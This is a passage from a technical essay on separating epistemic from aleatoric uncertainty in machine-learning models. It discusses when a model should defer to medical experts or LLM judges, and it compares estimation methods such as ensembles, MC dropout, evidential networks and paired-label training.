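But the expert may not know which half is right either. Suppose the expert picks the correct half with probability $q$, whichever it is, and predicts accordingly. The expert's accuracy is then $0.15+0.70q$, which beats the model's 60% only if $q$ is above about 0.64. An expert who is right about the relation three times in five would do worse than the model, even though the epistemic uncertainty is large. Large epistemic uncertainty shows only that somebody could do better with the same inputs.

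Neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty by itself determines whether deferring is justified. Deferring to this expert is bad in case A because the expert has no more information than the model, and in case B it may be good or bad depending on $q$.

### An expert who can see more

Now suppose the expert can examine the patient and has the result of a blood test that the model never sees. The test divides patients like the one in case A into two equal groups, with relapse rates of 90% and 30%. The average is still 60%, so the models' estimate was right. The expert predicts a relapse in the first group and none in the second, and is right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% overall. Deferring case A now reduces the error rate by 20 percentage points, although the epistemic part was zero.

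The law of total variance, which separated noise from disagreement among models, also describes what the test does. With $z$ for the result of the test,

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_z\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x,z]\big).$$

For case A this is $0.24=0.15+0.09$. All of the 0.24 counts as aleatoric for the model, but the 0.09 disappears for anyone who has the test result. More patients recorded with the old inputs would not remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only given certain information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of the added feature suggested, and a deferral often changes that information.

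Doctors use information that models lack. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) cites earlier work on acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where a standard score rates risk from nine variables. Physicians may also consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which the score leaves out. A model trained only on the nine variables can't make up for the missing information, however many patients it learns from.

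The same reasoning applies when a language model gets an unclear request. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that asking the user can resolve this aleatoric uncertainty, whereas searching documents cannot reveal what the user meant. But asking the user for a fact they don't know tries their patience without reducing the epistemic uncertainty. Whether a deferral helps depends on whether the person asked has the missing information.

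The epistemic threshold is therefore awkward in medicine, where the person who takes over can usually examine the patient. It never defers case A, whatever the penalty for deferring, which is correct if the case would go to a second reader of the same image but possibly quite wrong if it would go to a clinician at the bedside. A threshold on total uncertainty at least makes the case a candidate for deferral, but the model's uncertainty alone provides no evidence of whether a bedside examination would help.

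### Ambiguity that favours the expert

Soen and colleagues derive a deferral rule less directly, in a way that makes the expert's role in ambiguous cases explicit. They reweight the data towards cases where the model's loss is low, with a penalty for moving far from the original data, and separately do the same for the expert. A case goes to the expert if it is more typical of the expert's reweighted data than of the model's.

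With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty and a strength $\gamma$, the weight of a case is proportional to $e^{-L_m(x)/\gamma}$ for the model and $e^{-L_e(x)/\gamma}$ for the expert. Up to a constant, the ratio of the two is

$$e^{-(L_m(x)-L_e(x))/\gamma},$$

so a threshold on the ratio is a threshold on $L_m-L_e$, and we are back at the comparison of model and expert.

That version is hard to train because $L_m$ and $L_e$ are averages over possible outcomes, and most datasets record only one outcome per case. Soen and colleagues therefore use another version, which reweights pairs of case and outcome. They relate it to Chow's rule under altered probabilities, which are obtained by multiplying the probability of each outcome by $e^{-\ell_e/\gamma}$, where $\ell_e$ is the expert's loss if that outcome occurs, and rescaling. This gives more weight to outcomes that the expert would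 predict correctly. They write that the altered rule defers when the labels are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert".

The alteration can cause too much deferral. Suppose that in case A the expert would predict no relapse, and take $\gamma=0.5$, the value in Soen and colleagues' main experiments. The alteration lowers the chance of relapse from 0.60 to 0.17, and if consultation is free, the altered rule defers even though the expert would be right only 40% of the time. Soen and colleagues train a stricter rule, which they prove defers only where the altered rule does. In this example, it keeps the case.

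The experiments used a second image classifier, usually a larger one, as the "expert". All the deferral methods performed similarly on clean data, but they differed when the expert was a specialist, trained on only a fifth of the examples outside its speciality. With a specialist expert, deferring whenever the first classifier had low confidence did extremely badly on skin images. The low-confidence images are still the hard ones, but a specialist may be no better at them. The paper's own method came first or second across the corrupted datasets, although on some of them it did worse than a simpler method that directly predicts whether the expert will beat the first classifier.

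With several experts, the decision also depends on which outcomes are in doubt. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, first compute the set of labels that remain plausible for a case, then choose the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. Two skin lesions with the same entropy could go to different dermatologists if different diagnoses remain plausible. The method needs no trained deferral rule, and it reduced the number of training labels per expert by up to 91.3% while maintaining accuracy when data were scarce.

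### Asking instead of handing over

Deferring also discards the model's information. Pugnana and colleagues give a small example in which this loss matters. A label has four possible values, and two yes-or-no features together determine it. The model receives only the first feature, such as a summary of vital signs, and the doctor receives only the second, such as the patient's spoken history. Each can narrow the label to two values and is right half the time.

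No deferral rule can get above 50% accuracy here, because deferring only replaces one 50/50 guess with another. If the doctor passes the second feature to a model that uses both, the prediction is always right. The model and the doctor each have perfect information about the relation between feature and label, so all of their uncertainty is aleatoric, yet none of it remains once they combine their features.

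Pugnana and colleagues propose an alternative called "learning to ask", which trains a second model that takes the expert's input along with the original features. The system consults the expert when the first model's expected loss exceeds the second model's by more than a threshold, which depends on how many consultations the hospital can manage. This is the same as the earlier comparison, except that the expert and model together replace the expert alone.

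They tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had read for four conditions. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, asking did about as well as deferring. When the expert instead gave the proportion of physicians who reported each condition, asking improved accuracy over deferral by up to about 5%, with the largest gain when the first model handled a tenth of the images alone. The comparison somewhat favors the proportions, because they pool several physicians' readings, while the simulated verdict is a random draw based on them. Still, the result fits the four-label example, because the gain came from information that a bare verdict leaves out.

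### Thresholds against learned rules on medical images

A threshold on uncertainty requires no record of an expert's past answers, and one can change the deferral rate without retraining. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five such thresholds with two learned rules on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Four of the thresholds used the variance across ten predictions from different versions of a network, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty under squared loss. The fifth used how close a single network's probability was to one half, which doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

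Each method's score was its balanced accuracy on the images it kept, which is the average of its accuracy on diseased and on healthy eyes. If a method defers the right images, this score should rise as it defers more. Both learned rules improved at first and then got worse, one from about 15% deferral and the other from about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting also produced large jumps in the deferral rate.

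The thresholds did better on the whole, but the result depended heavily on how the variance was obtained. SWAG, which samples networks from a distribution fitted to the weights visited during training, improved steadily as it deferred more, as did a Bayesian neural network and the single network's probability. MC Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network at prediction time, got steadily worse, although it matched SWAG's balanced accuracy (0.766) with no deferral.

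Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur changed little, but with noise, one learned rule lost accuracy at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended. On photographs from a different camera, all seven methods had a balanced accuracy between 0.44 and 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5, so there was no point in testing deferral. The evidence for robustness therefore covers artificial blur and noise, but not a change of camera, which a hospital is more likely to encounter.

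The learned rules in this study were also limited by their training, which applied a fixed penalty for deferring and included no information about how well an ophthalmologist would do. In effect, they learned a reject option. The study therefore compares two ways of finding the model's own errors, and does not show whether thresholds would beat a rule that had learned which cases the expert handles well.

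Results for learning to defer were more favourable in an earlier study. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 networks and gave their predictions, along with two entropy measures, to another small network that either diagnosed the patient or deferred. Wundram and Baumgartner used this method to learn when to defer glaucoma images. For fluid around the lungs, the method reached an F1 score of 0.96 while deferring 36% of patients, whereas a learned rule without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69%. The F1 score combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of sick patients found.

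Liu and colleagues also tried a plain threshold on disagreement, using the entropy of the networks' votes. This entropy is zero in case A, where every network would vote for a relapse, and 1 bit in case B, where the votes split evenly. On the heart attack task, the threshold nearly matched the learned rule, deferring 51% of patients compared with the rule's 49%. It failed on a third task, predicting whether patients had other illnesses, because all 50 networks voted alike for 86% of patients. The threshold could therefore defer at most 14%, and the F1 score rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. The learned rule deferred 49% and reached 0.82.

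Many of those unanimous votes must have been wrong. The cause could be noise in the outcome or a fault that all the networks shared, and we can't tell which from the votes. A threshold on disagreement could not have flagged these cases because the networks agreed, but a clinician with the full record might have helped.

### When experts label a language model's judgements

The assumption behind the epistemic threshold holds better in a recent application to LLM judges, which are large language models that grade text in place of human experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) asks the judge to predict what share of experts would choose each label, because experts often disagree. More expert labels improve the estimate of those shares but can't make the experts agree, so deferring to experts reduces epistemic uncertainty without reducing aleatoric uncertainty,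 as the rule requires.

Lail treats the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of expert labels, learns that number from labels already collected, and averages the prediction with any labels the item has. The entropy of this average splits into expected disagreement among experts and mutual information. An item with many labels can have high entropy because the experts are divided, and another label would then add little information.

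The main test used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had labeled the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Each pair started with zero to ten labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the pairs to send for more labels. Lail measured how much the new labels reduced the distance between the estimated and actual shares of each label, summed over the chosen pairs.

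| How the rule ranks items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction (total) | 8.2 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty for the same number of items, and the total ranking did no better than chance. Lail's formulas explain why. The judge's prediction was worth about five labels on nearly every item. Two items with the same estimated shares have the same entropy, but if one has no labels and the other has ten, one more label reduces the expected squared error about seven times as much on the unlabeled item.

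Counting labels does almost as well, and the difference of 0.7 is well within the margin of error. Since the judge was about equally reliable on every item, the number of existing labels carried nearly all the information about ignorance. Lail's planned main comparison used a different epistemic score. That score removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over the total was inconclusive. The 83% figure comes from one of several further comparisons, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

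A separate test with 500 simulated dice gives better evidence that the two parts can be separated for a real judge. The judge read descriptions of three-sided dice, some more informative than others, and predicted how they would fall. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The aleatoric estimate had correlations of −0.12 and 0.45 with the same two quantities. But total uncertainty also tracked the error fairly well, at 0.57, because this judge predicted equal chances when it had no information about a die. So ranking by the epistemic part gave no clear advantage over ranking by the total in choosing which dice to defer.

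Confidence alone can be enough to decide when to defer if the second opinion comes from a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cheap judge that passes its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive model. The combination kept 99% of the expensive model's accuracy at a lower cost. On several benchmarks, the cheap judge fell short mainly on its low-confidence verdicts, so deferring could help most in the cases with the highest total uncertainty.

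## How are the two parts estimated?

The formulas for the split assume we already have a posterior. Estimating the two parts from data is hard because we can't tell noise from ignorance with only one label per input, which is all a training set normally has.

Suppose we know that one coin is fair and that another is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. The chance of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both. After each lands heads once, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the fair coin but 1 for the other.

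| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed coin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

All the uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric and all the uncertainty about the other coin is epistemic, but the difference doesn't show until the second toss, and it grows with more tosses. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two forecasters who both give tails a probability of 1/3. One thinks the tosses are independent, and the other thinks the coin always lands the same way. The first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, while the second still gives it 1/3.

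*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to X-rays. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Every scan with that prediction may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both situations. If a second doctor labels each scan independently, the two doctors disagree on half the scans in the first situation and on none in the second.

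A patient either relapses or doesn't, and that single outcome isn't enough to estimate the patient's probability of relapse. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains that the usual solution is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcome probabilities, so that the outcomes of a hundred similar patients can be used to estimate the probability for one. Every method that learns from one label per input needs some assumption of this kind, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be badly wrong when the assumption fails.

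### Ensembles

A deep ensemble has perhaps five or ten networks, each trained from different random starting weights and with the training data in a different order. Training pulls the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but their predictions differ where data are scarce because the random choices still matter there. The predictions aren't guaranteed to differ by the right amount, since the spread comes from the training procedure and not from an explicit posterior. One variant trains each network on a different random subset of the data, so the spread also reflects which cases happened to be in the sample.

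Training, storing and running ten networks takes ten times as much compute and memory as using one. Disagreement between the networks also doesn't reveal errors that they all share. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated yes-or-no outcome whose probability changes slowly over part of the input range and rapidly over the rest. With a large training set, the networks in an ensemble agreed closely but still missed part of the rapid variation.

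### Sampling around one trained network

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout, originally a way to prevent overfitting, switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time to approximate Bayesian inference. The engineer runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units off each time, and treats the 30 outputs as an ensemble.

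The weakness is that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. Consider a network with a single unit of weight $w$, which dropout switches off with probability $r$. The usual implementation divides the output by $1-r$ to keep its average at $w$, so the variance of the output is

$$\frac{w^2\,r(1-r)}{(1-r)^2}=w^2\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

This expression doesn't include the number of training cases, so more data can reduce the variance only by changing $w$. Epistemic uncertainty, however, should shrink as data accumulate.

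The Laplace approximation does depend on the amount of data. It places a normal distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values, and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log odds of relapse, and 60% of $n$ patients relapse. Ignoring the prior, the curvature is $0.24n$, so the variance of the log odds is $1/(0.24n)$. A small change in the log odds changes the probability by 0.24 times as much, which gives

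$$\text{epistemic variance}\approx\frac{0.24^2}{0.24\,n}=\frac{0.24}{n}.$$

The epistemic variance is 0.01 for 24 patients and 0.001 for 240, while the variance from noise stays near 0.24. In a real network, the full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so engineers usually approximate it or compute it for the last layer only.

SWAG fits a normal distribution to weights recorded at intervals late in training, as the optimiser moves around a good solution, and then samples networks from that distribution. Unlike Laplace, it doesn't compute the curvature. Both methods sample only networks near one solution, so they miss quite different networks that would fit the data equally well.

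### Outputs for the noise

A classifier's probabilities already describe noise, since a probability $p$ implies a variance of $p(1-p)$. A network that predicts a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, needs a second output for the noise variance. The standard design outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s$, and trains both by minimising

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s}+\frac12\log s.$$

The first term penalises a small $s$ when the prediction is far off, and the second penalises a large $s$ in general. For a fixed $\mu$, setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero shows that the best $s$ is the average squared error. If the true mean is $\mu_f$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma_f^2$, that average is

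$$s=\sigma_f^2+(\mu_f-\mu)^2.$$

Suppose similar patients stay 8 days on average with a variance of 4, but the network predicts 5 days. The noise output will then approach 4 + (8 − 5)² = 13, and more than two-thirds of the estimated noise will be the network's own error. An overfitted network, by contrast, fits the training outcomes so closely that its noise output is too small.

The extra output adds almost no computation, but it does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal therefore combined it with Monte Carlo dropout and applied the law of total variance to the dropout samples.

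### Distance from the training data

Another family of methods measures how far a new case lies from the training cases. Distance between raw images means little, so these methods measure distance in the network's last hidden layer. An ordinary network may map very different images to nearly the same point in that layer. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs. Combined with connections that carry each layer's input forward unchanged, it helps keep different inputs apart.

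SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Its variance formula is close to the one for Franc and Paplham's fitted line, but uses hidden features instead of the raw inputs. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a normal distribution to the hidden features of each class after training. It takes low density under these distributions as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the ordinary prediction as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

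Both methods need one network and one pass per case. SNGP was also among the methods that came closest to the known posterior risk in the tests by Wizgall and colleagues. But distance is a weak indicator of how well the network fits the outcomes. A patient can resemble thousands of training cases and still get a poor prediction because the network is too simple to capture the relation between inputs and outcomes. DDU is also harder to use for explaining deferrals because its two numbers, a density and an entropy, have different units and can't be added to give a total.

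### Dirichlet outputs

Evidential networks aim to get both parts from a single pass by outputting a distribution over probabilities. For several classes this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, and for two classes it reduces to a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. One can read these roughly as counts of relapses and non-relapses. The mean is $p=a/(a+b)$ and the variance, which is the epistemic part, is

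$$\frac{p(1-p)}{a+b+1}.$$

Counts of 60 and 40 give a predicted chance of relapse of 0.6 and an epistemic variance of 0.0024. Counts of 1.2 and 0.8 give the same chance, but the epistemic variance is 0.08, a third of the total variance.

The hard part is training a network to output the right counts. No dataset lists the correct distribution over probabilities for a patient, so training compares the network's distribution $Q$ with the single observed outcome. A common loss is

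$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),$$

where $\theta$ is a candidate probability, $Q_0$ is a flat distribution and the second term penalises $Q$ for departing from it.

Bengs and colleagues object that minimising such a loss doesn't yield faithful epistemic uncertainty. For squared loss and log loss, the loss at the mean of $Q$ is never higher than the average loss over $Q$. When $\lambda$ is zero, training therefore pushes the network to concentrate $Q$ on one value, and the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero even after only ten cases.

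A positive $\lambda$ prevents this collapse but creates another problem. In Bayesian updating on $N$ similar patients, the data terms add up but the prior counts only once, so its influence fades as $N$ grows. In evidential training, the penalty applies to every patient. The objective for the whole group is $N$ times the average loss plus $N$ times the penalty, so $N$ does not affect where the minimum is, and the penalty's influence does not fade as $N$ grows.

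In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) derive the counts that minimize log loss and several related training objectives. These are the prior counts plus $1/\lambda$ times the true class probabilities. If the chance of relapse is 0.6, the prior counts are 1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the counts approach 7 and 5 whether the network is trained on a thousand such patients or a million. The epistemic variance approaches 0.019. If the engineer sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 instead, the counts approach 61 and 41, and the variance approaches 0.0023. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore changes the variance, which is supposed to measure the network's ignorance, by a factor of eight.

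The evidence for this objection is uneven. Shen and colleagues find an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero when it is minus infinity. The coin simulation by Bengs and colleagues is also weaker support than it seems. Uncertainty in the simulation falls as the number of tosses grows, and it depends almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$. The entropy of $Q$ for a fair coin is 6.53 both with 100 tosses at $\lambda=0.1$ and with 10,000 tosses at $\lambda=10$. One would expect this pattern if the penalty had counted once for the whole dataset, as in Bayesian updating. The better evidence is the separate derivation by Shen and colleagues and their experiment on real images, in which the accuracy of evidential networks rose with more training data while the epistemic estimates stayed almost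 constant.

Changing the loss probably won't help. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful distributions over probabilities in the way that log loss rewards faithful probabilities. The two coins make this plausible, because any loss computed from the first toss has the same expected value for both coins, whatever $Q$ the network outputs. So the $Q$ that minimises the expected loss for the fair coin also minimises it for the other.

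Evidential networks remain popular, and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers consider them state of the art for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues explain how this is compatible with the objection. Training can raise the counts on familiar inputs and leave them low elsewhere, which helps detection even if the counts have no statistical meaning. They recommend training an ensemble on random subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to imitate the ensemble's spread. Prediction then takes little compute, but training the ensemble still requires additional compute.

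### Two labels for each case

If the trouble is that each case has one label, one can collect a second. Johnson and colleagues train a network on triples: an input and two independent labels for it. For ten classes, the network outputs a probability for each of the 100 possible pairs. They then measure how much the prediction for the second label changes once the network receives the first. If $p(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ and $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability of a second $y$ after a first, the epistemic variance is

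$$V(y)=p(y)\,\big(p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big).$$

For the fair coin, the formula gives ½ × (½ − ½) = 0, and for the coin with two identical sides it gives ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼. The formula works because the probability that both labels are $y$ is the average of the squared true probabilities of $y$ over all the cases the network can't tell apart. Subtracting the square of the average true probability leaves the variance of the true probabilities.

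In case B, half the models give a relapse probability of 0.95 and half give 0.25, so a second relapse after a first would have a probability of 0.804. The formula gives an epistemic variance of 0.6 × (0.804 − 0.6) = 0.1225, the same as before, but this time it is calculated from labels instead of the disagreement of several networks.

Johnson and colleagues call using the first label "cheating", by analogy with a student who needs to peek at someone else's answer only when unsure of their own. They prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, the average of $V$ equals the average squared distance between the predicted and the true probability. The result holds even if the network doesn't have the right form, so the estimate includes errors that every network in an ensemble might share. It also gives an interval for the true probability, which lies within 0.1 of the prediction in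 at least 95% of the cases where $V$ is at most 0.0005.

Their test on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by at least 50 people, shows the benefit of training on a second label for each image. An ensemble of eight networks had an average epistemic variance of 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. When the researchers added classes and scrambled the centre of each image, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The better of their two networks trained on pairs of labels estimated 0.054 on the original task, where its actual error was 0.052, and 0.153 on the harder one, where its actual error was 0.150.

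For numerical outcomes, using pairs of outcomes keeps poor predictions from inflating the noise output. If two independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ share the same input, the average of $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ is the noise variance, and this expression doesn't include the network's prediction.

If the second label is copied from the first instead of collected separately, the two always match, so $p(y\mid y)$ is 1 and the formula returns $p(1-p)$, the total variance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that in regression, a pair model trained with one outcome per input can likewise estimate only the total uncertainty.

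Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from two labels to $k$. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same prediction, the predicted distribution over probabilities matches the actual one. The aleatoric estimate then equals the average true noise in that group, and the epistemic estimate equals the true spread of probabilities within it. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense comes from treating different cases as the same, and it can persist with unlimited data if the model is too simple to distinguish them.

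Their method can be added to an existing classifier. One sorts cases into groups with similar predictions, collects $k$ labels for each case in a calibration set, and records each label's share for that case. These shares form the group's estimated distribution over probabilities. With only two labels per case, the choice of uncertainty measure matters. Suppose every patient in a group has a true probability of 0.6. Two labels will differ 48% of the time, and half that rate gives the correct noise variance, 0.24. But the entropy of two labels is 1 bit when they differ and 0 when they agree, so it averages 0.48 bits, while the true noise entropy is 0.971 bits. About half of the noise would therefore be counted as epistemic uncertainty. More labels per case reduce this error.

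Ahdritz and colleagues prove how many calibration cases are enough for the method to reach a given precision. This number rises steeply with the number of classes and the number of labels per case. With two classes and two labels per case, about 1,000 cases per group are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the same precision, the number is about 8,200 with ten classes and two labels per case, and about 280,000 with ten classes and five labels per case. These are upper limits, so the method may work with fewer.

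For many medical deferrals, the second label can't be obtained because, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, a health outcome happens only once per patient. Two radiologists can read the same mammogram, but their disagreement measures noise in the readings, not noise in whether the woman has cancer. They could agree perfectly because both missed the same faint tumour.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check that needs only one label per case. Among all cases with the same predicted distribution over probabilities, the share of positive outcomes should equal the mean of that distribution. The check can detect a wrong mean, but a model that swapped the two coins' distributions would pass, because both have a mean of 1/2.

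### Separate heads for noise and error

Most of these methods compute both parts from the same set of predicted probabilities, and in practice the two tend to rise and fall together. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each part its own path through the network and its own training target.

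Their main design starts with a small language model with fixed weights. Its output feeds three separate sets of trainable weights, called heads. The first predicts human-labelled concepts in a text, such as whether a review is positive about the food, and a final layer uses these concepts to make the overall prediction. The aleatoric head learns to predict how much the annotators disagreed. If three of five annotators call a concept positive and two call it unknown, the target is the entropy of those shares, 0.67 nats. The epistemic head learns to predict the size of the first head's error. The aleatoric and epistemic heads share no trainable weights, so training one on its target can't alter the other, and a penalty encourages them to draw on different features.

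On five datasets with labelled ambiguity, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for methods such as ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with annotator disagreement, against 0.41 for an ensemble. On two question-answering datasets, where ambiguity was measured by how often each answer occurs in a corpus, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42, against 0.25 and 0.21. The epistemic estimate tracked errors only slightly better than an ensemble's did.

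Much of this follows from how the researchers trained the network. They trained the aleatoric head directly on annotator disagreement and, in the main runs, penalized correlation between the two estimates. In 24 runs without this penalty, all with the same random seed, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, still far below the ensemble's 0.79. But in the runs that varied the amount of training data, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with annotator disagreement was only about 0.36, lower than the ensemble's.

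A low correlation between the estimates isn't always desirable either. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true epistemic and aleatoric parts can be strongly correlated, for instance when a model makes most of its errors on ambiguous inputs. Forcing the estimates to be less correlated would then make them less accurate.

A more basic doubt is whether the epistemic head's target isolates epistemic uncertainty. For both coins, the correct prediction for the first toss is 1/2, which is always 1/2 away from the outcome. A head trained to predict this distance would output the same number for both coins, so it measures something closer to total uncertainty. The aleatoric head could tell the coins apart, because repeated labels would disagree for the fair coin and agree for the other. In this design, as in the paired methods, repeated labels provide the information that separates noise from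 ignorance, and the separate paths only keep that information from mixing with the rest.

Mukherjee and colleagues also use the two estimates to choose an action. On one of the question-answering datasets, they would accept a prediction when both estimates are low, collect data when only epistemic uncertainty is high, send the case to a person when only aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstain when both are high. The model's accuracy in these four groups was 76%, 66%, 83% and 60%, respectively. The model was therefore most accurate on the cases meant for human review, so the rule is hard to justify as a deferral policy unless the reviewer is even more accurate.

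### From an ensemble to two numbers

Most hospitals would have one label per patient and could afford a handful of networks, so an ensemble is the likely starting point. Take the five networks from the first section that gave relapse probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.26. To get the two numbers shown at a deferral:

1. Run the patient's data through every network and keep the five probabilities separately.
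2. Average them. The mean is 0.70, and its entropy is 0.88 bits. This is the total uncertainty.
3. Compute the entropy of each probability. The results are 0.08, 0.29, 0.47, 0.97 and 0.83 bits, and their average is 0.53. This is the aleatoric part.
4. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remaining 0.35 bits are the epistemic part.

The screen could then show a 70% chance of relapse, with 0.53 bits of estimated noise and 0.35 bits of disagreement among the networks. "Disagreement" is a safer label than "lack of data" because it describes what the ensemble measured. If all five networks had given a 70% chance, the same steps would give 0.88 bits of noise and no disagreement.

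With variance in place of entropy, the total is 0.210, the average of the five values of $p(1-p)$ is 0.116, and the epistemic part is 0.094. If we treat the five networks as random draws from all the networks the training procedure could have produced, the variance among them is too low by a fifth on average. Multiplying it by 5/4 corrects this and raises the epistemic part to 0.118. For fifty networks, the correction would be only about 2%.

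## How far can the two estimates be trusted?

The five-network ensemble gave 0.53 bits of noise and 0.35 bits of disagreement. These numbers can explain a deferral only if each tracks the true quantity it estimates and not the other, a property researchers call disentanglement. Ordinary datasets don't contain the true quantities, so the debate began with whether the two estimates rise and fall together, which is easier to measure.

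### Estimates that move together

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested nineteen uncertainty methods on two sets of photographs, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and the smaller CIFAR-10 (ten classes). Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over probabilities, so the entropy formulas can split their uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 means that both parts put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that no existing method separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

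Some correlation between the two estimates is expected, because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous photographs to learn from, so a model's epistemic uncertainty should be higher for those. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less by comparing the disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates. But the accuracy of those epistemic estimates is itself in doubt, and if they are inaccurate, the figure is probably too low. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network and a score that measures distance from the training data in the network's hidden features. The distance score had an advantage because its training included images corrupted in the same way and to the same degree as the test images, and it lost its lead when the corruption was one step stronger. A low correlation also doesn't show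 that either score is accurate.

Paplhám and colleagues replied by measuring the correlation between the true quantities. They treated the repeated human labels that CIFAR-10H provides for the CIFAR-10 test images as the true distribution, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the real noise in an image and the real regret of a network's prediction. This is nearly as high as the correlation Mucsányi and colleagues had found between the estimates on CIFAR-10, although the networks were different. Even perfect estimates would therefore have looked badly entangled on this dataset.

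True noise and true regret can become closely correlated when a network is trained on one label per image, because this tends to make the network nearly certain. Suppose it gives 99% for cat and 1% for dog. If every annotator says cat, there is no noise and the regret under log loss is 0.01 bits. If 60% say cat and 40% say dog, the noise is 0.97 bits and the regret is 1.70 bits. Both are high for the ambiguous image because the network never learned that it was ambiguous. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on the full set of annotators' answers instead, the typical correlation between true regret and true total loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76 across eight image datasets.

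So a high correlation doesn't prove that the estimates have failed, let alone that they have succeeded. Proving either requires comparing the estimates with the true values.

### Repeated human labels

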